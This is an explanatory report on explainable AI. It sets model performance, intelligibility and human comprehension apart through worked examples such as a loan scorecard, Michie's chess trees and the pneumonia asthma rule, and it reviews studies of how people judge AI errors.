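# Understanding how a model functions: human comprehension, performance and intelligibility

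## Three parts of understanding how a model functions

Computer programs screen loan applications, read medical scans, rank search results and write text. Most of the newer ones are built with machine learning, in which developers run a procedure that works out the rules from past cases instead of writing every rule by hand. People who build these programs, rely on them or are affected by their decisions often want to know how they function. A branch of computer science, usually called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning, studies what is needed to explain this to them.

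Understanding how a model functions requires three things: evidence that the model does its task well (performance), a form that a person can follow (intelligibility), and a person who has actually grasped it (comprehension). Performance is a property of a model on a task, intelligibility is a property of a model for a given kind of reader, and comprehension is a state of one particular person. Researchers use these words inconsistently, and the division into three is a way of ordering their work, not a named theory.

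### Models, functions and black boxes

A model is a program, usually learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. For example, it might take an applicant's income and debts and output a decision to approve or refuse the application. Other models output a price, a diagnosis or a paragraph of text. Training adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the known answers for a set of past cases. A program could match those answers just by storing the cases and looking them up, so developers keep some cases out of training and use them only for testing. Claims about a model's performance are based on these held-out data.

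An experiment from the 1980s shows the routine on a small scale. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, and Michael Bain took 999 chess positions with only a white king, a white rook and a black king on the board. They wrote each position as six numbers giving the squares of the pieces, with a label for whether the position was illegal with White to move. They trained a learning program on 698 of the positions, picked at random, and tested the result on the other 301. The program produced a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer, and the tree classified 98.7% of the test positions correctly. Always answering "legal" would have scored about 66%. Michie and Bain had also given the program the differences between every pair of the six numbers, and without them it reached only 69%. Their paper accompanies *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge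 Enhancement*, by Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988).

A model's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs. "How a model functions" also includes the steps between them. Someone can know a model's output for any input without knowing the steps that produce it. Conversely, a programmer may know every step of a long calculation and still be unable to predict its output for a given input without running it.

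A model is a black box when its owner hides its inner workings, or when they are visible but too complex for the reader to follow. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) classifies both as opaque systems. Its example of the first kind is a company that licenses its software to others but keeps the workings secret. With the second kind, anyone can inspect the code, but doing so gives no insight into how the system gets from input to output. The distinction matters when someone complains that a model is a black box, because publishing the code would end the secrecy without reducing the complexity.

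### An invented example: two loan-screening models

In this invented example, a bank has records of 1,000 past loans that it kept out of training, and it knows which borrowers repaid. A model is right about a case if it approves a borrower who repaid or refuses one who did not.

One model is a scorecard with three rules. An applicant gets one point each for a steady income over the past year, two years without a missed payment, and debts below a third of income. Two or more points mean approval. The other model is an ensemble of 300 decision trees. Each tree applies its own series of tests to the applicant's file and outputs "approve" or "refuse", and the ensemble outputs the majority answer. A reader at the bank studies each model, then predicts its decisions for 40 new applicants.

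| | Scorecard (three rules) | Ensemble (300 trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants it approves | 60% | 60% |
| Right on held-out cases | 870 of 1,000 | 890 of 1,000 |
| Decisions the reader predicts correctly | 34 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The ensemble performs better, with 110 errors in 1,000 cases against the scorecard's 130. Although the two models approve applicants at the same rate, they compute different functions. Because there are only two possible outputs, the models disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong, and those applicants' decisions depend on which model the bank uses. If the scorecard makes every error the ensemble makes, the models disagree on 20 applicants; if they share no errors, they disagree on 240.

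To judge whether a model is intelligible, one has to look at its form. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so the scorecard's function fits in a table of eight rows, four of which end in approval. A clerk who has memorised the table knows what the scorecard does with every possible applicant, but not which steps it uses. One programmer might add up points and another might write the eight rows as separate instructions, and both programs would compute the same function. With the ensemble, the bank could print all 300 trees and hide nothing, and a patient person could take one applicant through every tree by hand. That person would learn one decision but hardly anything about how the ensemble behaves in general. A data scientist with software for summarising trees might understand more than a loan officer would, so a claim that a model is intelligible needs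 to specify the kind of reader.

The last row of the table shows comprehension. The reader correctly predicts 34 of the scorecard's 40 decisions, or 85%. Her six mistakes are her own, since the rules are the same for everyone, and a colleague who studied them longer might get all 40. On the ensemble she scores 24 of 40, or 60%, which is no evidence that she understands anything about how it decides. The ensemble approves 60% of applicants, so someone who knew only that and wrote "approve" 40 times would expect the same score.

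Her better score also doesn't show that the scorecard is good. She is predicting the model's decisions, not how borrowers will behave, and a reader who understood the scorecard perfectly would predict the 130 decisions it gets wrong as well as the 870 it gets right.

### Michie's three criteria

In 1988, Michie set out a precursor to this division, three criteria for machine learning called weak, strong and ultra-strong. A system meets the weak criterion if it uses sample data to improve its performance on later data. Michie and Bain remarked that this includes many techniques that few people would call artificial intelligence, such as adaptive control and signal filtering. A system meets the strong criterion if it also "can communicate its internal updates in explicit symbolic form". Michie and Bain wanted those symbols to make sense to human practitioners, so that practitioners could learn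 what the machine had discovered.

Ultra-strong learning brings in the person. In the summary that *Learning to Play* (2026) gives of Michie's scheme, the system must be able to teach its hypothesis to a human. The human should then do better at the task, and Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, spell out what "better" means. They compare two groups drawn from the same population. One group studies examples of the task alone; the other studies the machine's explanation of what it learned. Both then work on new cases without looking back at the material, and the measure is a subtraction:

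effect of the explanation = mean score with the explanation − mean score from examples alone

The criterion requires a result above zero, with statistical tests to guard against chance. This standard is hard to meet. In a trial by Ai and colleagues, explanations produced with the help of language models gave learners no advantage over studying alone.

Michie's chess tree shows why he asked for intelligible terms and not just explicit symbols. All 49 of its nodes are explicit symbols, yet he and Bain called it "ramified and rather formless". They extracted a rule from a second, slightly smaller tree: if the fourth number minus the sixth is at least −0.5 and less than 0.5, the position is illegal. A chess player would say that the rook and the black king stand on the same rank. Since the numbers are whole, the two versions pick out exactly the same positions and a machine could use either,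 but the wording largely determines how easily a person can understand the rule.

CIGOL, a program by Michie's colleague Stephen Muggleton, dealt with this by getting its vocabulary from the user. In one session it had two examples of positions that are illegal because the kings stand next to each other. It used these to construct a new relation, which held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. It labelled the relation p39 and asked the user to name it. The user typed "adjacent", and the program's rules contained that word from then on.

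Michie and Hayes-Michie thought it dangerous to automate work such as air-traffic control or nuclear accident warning unless both computers and people could interpret the rules. They also had an example of perfect performance that experts struggled to understand. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had computed a database of about a hundred million positions for the chess ending of queen against two bishops, and users could look up the outcome and best move for any of them. The endgame scholar John Roycroft sent thirteen chess masters a 71-move win taken from Thompson's results and asked them to describe the play. Three replied. One found no special phases, another divided the play into three, and the third described phases but doubted that they were really there. He saw no pattern that would help a player find the manoeuvres in the right order, and suspected there was none. The masters learned remarkably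 little from the 71 faultless moves, but they had little more than this one line of play to go on, so their trouble does not prove that the ending is beyond people.

Michie's weak, strong and ultra-strong learning correspond only loosely to performance, intelligibility and comprehension. His criteria are cumulative, so learning must meet the weak criterion to count as strong, but intelligibility doesn't require good performance, since a scorecard that is right half the time is just as easy to follow as a good one. The ultra-strong criterion also concerns how well people do the task itself, while comprehension concerns how well they can predict the model's decisions. At the bank, the ultra-strong test would be whether loan officers who have studied the scorecard judge new applicants better than officers who have studied only the past cases. This would coincide with a test of predicting the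 scorecard's decisions only if the scorecard were always right.

By these standards, most machine learning has stayed at the weak level. *Learning to Play* applies this conclusion even to AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human Go players. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, likewise observes that deep neural networks, models with many layers of simple computing units, often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that science has traditionally favoured. Language models are harder to classify because they can explain their answers in plain words. Strong learning requires an explanation to express what the system has learned, and a fluent explanation may not do so.

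### How writers use the words

Michie's criteria combine the machine and the person in one scheme. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) separate them in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, which calls understandability "a two-sided matter: model understandability and human understandability". They conclude that calling a model understandable requires naming an audience, since understandability depends on the audience's skills and aims as well as on the model. Doran and colleagues give the example of a doctor who explains the same diagnosis to a patient through a few high-level findings and to a colleague through a technical chain from symptoms and test results.

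The literature agrees fairly well up to this point, but it diverges over the terms "intelligible", "comprehensible" and "interpretable". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define intelligibility as "the characteristic of a model to make a human understand its function". They take "function" to mean how the model works, but add that the reader doesn't need an explanation of its internal structure, which blurs the distinction between what a model does and how it does it. They define comprehensibility as the ability of a learning algorithm to represent what it has learned in a form people can understand. Both terms therefore describe properties of the machine.

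Doran and colleagues call a system interpretable if its user can "study and understand how inputs are mathematically mapped to outputs". They call it comprehensible if it emits symbols along with its output, such as words or pictures, that let the user relate the input to the output. A system can therefore be both comprehensible and opaque. An image classifier that answers "factory" and lists the objects it detected would be comprehensible in this sense even if nobody could follow its workings. In the research of Ai and colleagues, "human comprehension" is a score that people earn on new cases, which gives the word a third meaning, alongside a way of representing knowledge and the emission of symbols.

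The meaning of "intelligible" also varies. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach define intelligibility as stakeholders' ability to understand and monitor a system's behaviour as far as their goals require. This definition makes intelligibility hard to distinguish from comprehension. They note that writers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "intelligibility" interchangeably, and rightly insist that a claim of intelligibility must be tested on the people concerned.

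In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) review the competing uses of comprehensibility, intelligibility and understandability, and decline to separate them from interpretability. They argue that intelligibility is one possible way to measure interpretability, not a different goal. That may be enough for someone choosing a method for a hospital, but it leaves no way to describe the two clerks who study the same three-rule scorecard and come away with different scores. The scorecard is the same for both, so the difference between the clerks needs its own term.

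From here on, intelligibility means how far a model's form allows a given kind of reader to follow how it works. Comprehension means what a particular person has understood about the model, as shown by what that person can do. Where a source calls a model "interpretable", "transparent" or "comprehensible" because of its form, this report uses "intelligible". People's results on a test after studying a model are evidence of comprehension, whatever the source calls them. An explanation is a text, a picture or a simpler model that describes the model, and it can be easy to follow but wrong. Its faithfulness, which Markus and colleagues call fidelity, is how accurately it reflects what the model does.

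## Performance: how well the model does its task

Understanding how a model functions includes knowing how well it performs, because a person then knows what she can rely on it to do and where it fails. A clerk who can predict every decision of the bank's scorecard still needs its record on past cases to know whether those decisions are good.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) separates these kinds of knowledge using three functions. The first gives the true answer for each input, the second gives the model's output, and the third marks the model's errors, where the two differ. The paper reviews 32 papers that tested people's understanding of models and finds that every test concerned at least one of the three functions. Someone can know a lot about one and little about another. An experienced loan officer might notice that the ensemble tends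 to make errors on seasonal workers and still have no idea what its 300 trees do.

### Measures of performance

Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that a model gets right. The scorecard gets 870 of 1,000 right, or 87%, and the ensemble gets 890, or 89%. The error rate is the remainder, 13% for the scorecard and 11% for the ensemble. Both measures count all mistakes equally, although a bank usually loses more on a borrower who defaults than on a good customer it turns away. If each model approves 600 of the 1,000 applicants, the ensemble's 20 fewer errors are ten fewer bad loans and ten fewer wrongful refusals. A model that approved more people could have a higher accuracy and still approve more bad loans.

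An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. In a set of 14,199 pneumonia patients discussed below, 1,542 died. A program that predicted survival for everyone would be right for about 89% of them but would identify nobody at risk. For data like these, researchers often use the area under the curve, or AUC. Each patient who died is paired with each patient who survived, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. If a model gave risks of 0.9 and 0.6 to two patients who died, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two who survived, it ordered three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

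A model that predicts a number, such as a house price, is rarely exactly right, so we measure its performance by how far off it is. Suppose it predicts prices of 200, 310 and 150 thousand, and the houses sell for 201, 310 and 147 thousand. The errors are 1, 0 and 3 thousand, and the mean squared error, in units of thousands squared, is (1 + 0 + 9) / 3 ≈ 3.3. Squaring makes one error of three thousand count as much as nine errors of one thousand, which suits tasks where large errors cause most of the harm.

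Many models output a probability, and calibration is how closely those probabilities match the actual frequency of outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 applicants a 90% chance of repaying, about 90 of them repay. The expected calibration error, a common summary, groups cases by predicted probability and averages the gaps between predicted and actual rates, weighted by group size. If only 80 of those 100 applicants repay, the gap is 10 points. If the model gives another 300 applicants a 60% chance and 180 repay, the gap is zero. The expected calibration error is then (100 × 10 + 300 × 0) / 400 = 2.5 points. Good calibration isn't enough by itself. In a data set where about 11% of pneumonia patients died, a model that gave every patient an 11% risk of death would be almost perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

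### Whether two points are a real difference

The bank's 1,000 held-out loans are a sample, and another 1,000 would have given slightly different scores. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), measures this variation, where p is the accuracy and n the number of cases. For the scorecard it is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011, just over one percentage point. About 95% of samples give an accuracy within two standard errors of the true value, so each model's score has a margin of about two points either way. The scorecard's range is therefore 85% to 89% and the ensemble's is 87% to 91%. Because these ranges overlap, the ensemble's lead might be due to chance.

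However, both models judged the same applicants, and two separate margins of error don't account for this. Only the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong can help decide which is better. Suppose the models disagree on 60 applicants, with the ensemble right about 40 and the scorecard about 20. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 60 tosses come out at least that unevenly less than 2% of the time, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Now suppose they disagree on 200 applicants, split 110 to 90. The ensemble still leads by 20 cases, but 200 tosses come out at least that unevenly about 18% of the time, so its lead may well be chance.

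*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison whenever two language models answer the same questions. Pairing helps more when the models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the bank's two models made unrelated errors, they would disagree on about 211 applicants (0.87 × 0.11 + 0.13 × 0.89 ≈ 0.211), and pairing would barely help.

Published comparisons of language models often rely on less evidence than the bank has. HumanEval, a widely used programming test, has 164 problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that a model scoring 50% on it has a standard error of 4 points, so the margin of error is about eight points either way. Even on a few thousand questions, a two-point gap is often small enough to be due to chance, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons. Language models usually pick their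 words partly at random, so one model's score can change between two runs of a test by more than the reported gap between two models. Questions also tend to come in related batches, and five questions about one passage provide less information than five unrelated ones. Researchers who ignore these complications report margins that are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

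### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

Careful statistics can't help if the score measures the wrong thing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks performed best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors. Another system was less accurate but expressed what it had learned as rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

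The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger, because their risk is much higher without that care. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care as the ones in the training data. A model that rated asthmatics as low-risk matched their outcomes and so scored better.

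The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma information, but they rejected the networks because they had no good way to find out what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let the researchers correct it by changing a single weight.

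Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its prediction is a sum of terms that a doctor can inspect one at a time. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than that of the other methods they tried, but it too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care explained these patterns as well, and proposed that experts delete or redraw such terms after investigation.

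Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) object to this repair in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. The data could be used to estimate how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the hospitals wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive if sent home. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients. Lasko and colleagues argue that editing the asthma term fixes one visible failure of that assumption, but the model still estimates the wrong probability. They are right, because the new value comes from an expert's judgement and not from any record of asthmatics who stayed at home. They also credit the readable model with revealing the problem, which the AUC had not done.

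Asthma is probably the easiest of these patterns to spot. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* analyses pneumonia records from 1989 and finds sudden jumps in the risk of death at particular values of a blood test. The untreated risk should rise smoothly, so the jumps probably occur because doctors change the treatment at certain thresholds.

### Uneven errors and changing cases

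A model with high average accuracy can also work badly for a particular group of people. Suppose that 100 of the bank's 1,000 held-out applicants are self-employed and that 40 of the ensemble's 110 errors fall on them. It is then right about 60% of the self-employed and 92% of everyone else, and its overall accuracy is still 89%. The bank has to measure accuracy separately for each group to find this out, and the estimates for small groups are imprecise. With only 100 self-employed applicants, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten percentage points either way. Weld and Bansal (2018) point out in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that training for accuracy alone on historically biased data can cause such differences between groups.

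If the bank then opens a branch in a town where half the applicants are self-employed, the same ensemble will be about 76% accurate there. This problem is old in medicine. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Lasko and colleagues report that models still commonly work well at one hospital and much worse at a second. Adding data from the second hospital to the training set restores performance there, but the model may then do little better than chance at a third. Conditions can also change over time in one place. Weld and Bansal give the example of spam filters, whose use may change the messages they have to judge.

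Sometimes the original score was too high. The developers of CheXNet, a model that reads chest X-rays, first split their data by image rather than by patient, so images of the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data. They corrected the mistake, but the model still did not generalize to other hospitals. The performance of a sepsis warning model from Epic, a medical records software company, dropped partly because the new data used a more careful definition of sepsis.

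A score can also be misleadingly low. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model that fails a test because it can't reply in the required format. The model may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the other possible answers.

### What people believe about a model's errors

Even if the bank has measured everything correctly, a loan officer who knows that the ensemble is right 89% of the time still has to decide whether to trust it about a particular applicant. To do that, she needs an idea of when it goes wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people form such ideas. Participants watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line while an AI system called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Accepting a correct judgement earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Participants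 could instead have the computer work out the answer, which neither earned nor cost them anything, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Because the experimenters generated the defects at random, participants could do well only by learning when Marvin made errors.

On average, participants learned when Marvin was wrong. In one session, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds worked out that colour was irrelevant. People did better when one simple condition described all the errors than when it took two, and when that condition reliably separated right judgements from wrong ones. The setup favoured learning, since participants got immediate feedback on every choice. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter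 of participants to remove careless ones, which may have removed some who tried and failed to learn.

Language models' errors are rarely as tidy as Marvin's. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a pattern familiar to users: a model answers one question correctly, then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. People seem to predict a model's performance from what they know about other people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which solved 82% of them, while people averaged 67%. Whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as among 222 participants who predicted another person's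 results. A failure on an easy problem also lowered participants' opinion of ChatGPT more than a failure on a hard one.

In a smaller experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign each of 60 problems to a person or an AI system and then see the result. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use it only for the hard ones. 55% of participants ended up with this policy when the system had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 73% when the experimenters presented it as a neutral "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a related mistake, in which people expect an AI system that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

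A more capable model can do worse in practice if its abilities lead users to trust it with tasks it can't do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine two models that never fail at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may reasonably trust it with all mathematics, and will then get wrong answers to questions that the first model's user would never ask.

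To measure such inferences, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these responses across 79 kinds of task and trained a small language model to predict how beliefs would change. They then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual results of eight language models. For a user willing to rely on any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it came last for a user who required 99%. The second result is less convincing because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at that threshold, on a sample of 500 pairs of questions and with estimated rather than real beliefs.

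People also struggle to judge an answer they can see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and usually its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60, barely better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their answers reached 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about which answers to doubt that the explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People's estimates were noticeably better in the subset of cases where the explanation's wording ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal probability.

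The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, so the figures don't apply directly to them. But people still tend to trust wrong answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi with questions that AI models typically get wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in a film. Without AI advice, 27% of answers were correct and people said they didn't know 44% of the time. With it, 9% were correct and people said they didn't know 3% of the time, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The researchers chose the questions because models fail on them, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how useful AI advice is in general. It does suggest that people often fail to recognise the kinds of question a model gets wrong. Experience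 with AI may not help much. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* reports that in a study led by Aalto University, the most experienced users placed the most unwarranted faith in AI's answers.

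## Intelligibility: how far the form of a model can be followed

The pneumonia researchers spotted the asthma rule because one of their models had a form they could read. People who agree that form matters often disagree about what makes a model easy to follow.

### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three things people may mean by calling a model transparent. Simulatability means that a person can use the inputs and the model's numbers to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, number and step has its own meaning, such as a decision tree branch that stands for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency applies to training rather than to the finished model, and means that people understand the learning procedure well enough to prove, for instance,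 that it will always settle on the same answer.

Four kinds of model show how these senses come apart:

| | Can a person step through it? | Do its parts have meanings? | Do people understand the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list, three rules | Yes | Yes, if the inputs do | Depends on how the rules were found |
| Linear model, 500 inputs | Only on paper, slowly | Mostly | Yes |
| Decision tree, 20 levels | One case, but not the whole tree | Yes, if the inputs do | Mostly |
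| Neural network | Only if it is tiny | The inputs often, the inner numbers rarely | Only in part |

The bank's scorecard is a short rule list that anyone can work through in seconds. A list with rules like "if V17 is above 0.3" is just as quick to work through, even if nobody knows what V17 stands for, so a list can be simulatable without being decomposable. A reader can also follow a rule list without knowing whether a careful search, a rough shortcut or a committee produced it.

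A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each of 500 inputs would need about 83 minutes to work out one prediction. Each weight is still easy to interpret, as it is the amount the output rises when that input rises by one and the others stay the same. The training is also well understood. If no input merely repeats information in the others, there is a single best set of weights, and the training procedure is sure to find it.

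Lipton warns that these meanings are fragile. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, replies that this is a problem for using the model to learn about the world, and that a person can fully understand the function in either case. He is right about the function, but a reader who takes the weight to be the vaccine's effect would still be mistaken.

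A full decision tree with 20 levels of questions has 1,048,576 leaves, but each prediction uses only 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the work needed for a single prediction. The usual training procedure is easy to describe, since it repeatedly picks the question that most reduces the error, but small changes in the data can produce a different tree.

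A modest neural network with 500 inputs, two inner layers of 100 units and one output has 60,100 weights, few of which mean anything on their own. Lipton observed in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem. But a network with three inputs, two inner units and one output has only 11 adjustable numbers, and it is easier to work through than a linear model with 500 inputs. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently intelligible. He adds that human decision-makers are not transparent in any of the three senses.

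Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the senses as nested levels, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The list with V17 is a counterexample if the terms have Lipton's meanings. The nesting works better if algorithmic transparency means understanding how the model produces its output, as it does in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020). The paper's example is a program that finds the most similar past case and copies its answer. One sentence can describe that procedure, but following it by hand could mean comparing a new applicant with thousands of old ones.

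### Counting the parts

Testing whether people can follow a model takes time, so researchers often count something as a proxy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the usual reason for preferring small counts, that people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) lists the number of inputs, nonzero weights and bits needed to store the weights. For rule lists, *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (2020) adds up the lengths of all the rules. A catalogue of measures from DFKI, a German AI research centre, includes file size in bytes, a rough form of description length that can be applied to almost anything.

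To measure the bank's ensemble, suppose it uses 40 inputs and each of its 300 trees applies five tests in a row before reaching one of 32 leaves. Suppose also that each test takes five bytes to store and each leaf's output takes one bit.

| | Scorecard | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | 3 | 40 |
| Rules or trees | 3 rules | 300 trees |
| Different questions or tests | 3 | up to 9,300 |
| Leaves | none | 9,600 |
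| Nonzero weights | 3 | 300 equal votes |
| Questions answered for one applicant | 3 | 1,500 |
| Description length | 16 bytes | about 48,000 bytes |

The scorecard is far smaller on every count that applies to both models, though this is obvious without counting. Counts would be more useful for comparing models that are close in size, but there the choice of notation can decide the result. The scorecard has three weights and a pass mark, and it approves any applicant who passes at least two of the three tests. The same function can be written as three if-then rules with two conditions each, for a total rule length of six, or as a decision tree with five questions and six leaves, for a total of 11 nodes.

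Description length has a similar weakness. Given the three tests, the scorecard's table of eight answers takes eight bits to store, but so does the table for any of the 256 possible yes-or-no functions of those tests. They are all equally simple by this measure, even though some have no pattern that a reader could remember.

In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) tried to solve the problem with a single measure for all model families, decision complexity, which is the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. This is the number of nodes in a tree, the total number of nodes across all the trees in a forest, the number of inputs to a linear model (plus one if it has a constant), and the number of connections in a neural network. The ensemble has a decision complexity of 18,900, while the scorecard has 4 as a sum and 11 as a tree.

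The units are also unequal. A linear model with 500 inputs and a constant scores 501, and so does a tree with 250 questions and 251 leaves. If the tree is balanced, a clerk can classify an applicant with at most eight questions, which is much easier than the 500 multiplications the linear model requires. The linear model is easier to use if the clerk wants to know what happens when an applicant's income rises by a thousand. She reads off one weight, and the answer holds for every applicant, while the tree's answer may differ from one applicant to the next.

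Räz explains why no conversion rate between such counts is likely to work. People understand a linear model through the form of its formula, so learning how it behaves in one place tells them how it behaves everywhere. They understand a tree through how it divides up the possible inputs, and knowing one region tells them nothing about the others. He discusses multivariate adaptive regression splines, a method that combines both kinds of model. It penalises extra variables and extra splits when choosing between candidate models, but no theory determines how many splits one variable is worth. He also lists four things that make a function harder to grasp: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. A model can be simple in one of these ways and complicated in another.

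Some researchers accept the limit. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 methods on 216 data sets, but used tree size and the number of nonzero weights only to compare models within the same family. Others report different counts in one column. In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014), "model size" means the number of weights for linear models, leaves for trees and rules for rule lists. For an opaque model, the paper reports the number of inputs "for completeness", which makes the model appear no larger than a linear model that uses every input.

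Even within one family of models, a model with fewer parts may not be easier to follow. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) states that complexity measures are not interpretability measures, though they sometimes overlap, and cites Bratko's observation that shorter trees are often unnatural and unintuitive. For example, a doctor may find a tree with nine familiar questions easier to follow than one with four unfamiliar ones, but only tests on people can settle whether this is so.

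### Why a readable form is not enough

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehensibility. A person must also extract the relevant information from the model and reason about it correctly, using the necessary background knowledge. They adopt a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach: explainability = reasoning (transparency | context). The context includes the situation and what the person already knows.

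Their evidence that transparency is insufficient includes a mistake that Bell and colleagues observed in 2022. When people were shown a drawing of a decision tree and asked to pick the most important input, they tended to choose the one at the top. This can be wrong even for a tiny tree. The three tests in the bank's scorecard count equally, so the bank could draw it as a tree with any of them at the top without changing any decisions. If it put "steady income" there, a reader might see the entire model and still wrongly conclude that income matters most.

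A large tree poses a different problem because it is too big to take in. Sokol and Vogt point out that software can help by extracting short rules, or by comparing two neighbouring leaves to find a change that would reverse a decision. For example, it might show that an applicant would have been approved if her debts had been below a third of her income. Such an explanation is true of a tree of any size, though it covers only one case. Similar processing cannot make a short linear model intelligible if its inputs are meaningless numbers produced by another program.

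The misread tree shows that transparency isn't sufficient for comprehension. Whether it is necessary depends on what counts as comprehension. The participants who learned when Marvin made errors on the assembly line never saw inside it, and Sokol and Vogt accept that an explanation built by a separate program can be truthful about a model's behaviour. Transparency is therefore necessary for knowing a model's steps, but not for learning a good deal about what it does.

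### The Standard Interpretable Model

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) propose replacing informal claims about intelligibility with conditions that can be checked mathematically. They first describe a reader who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable for this reader if it meets three conditions.

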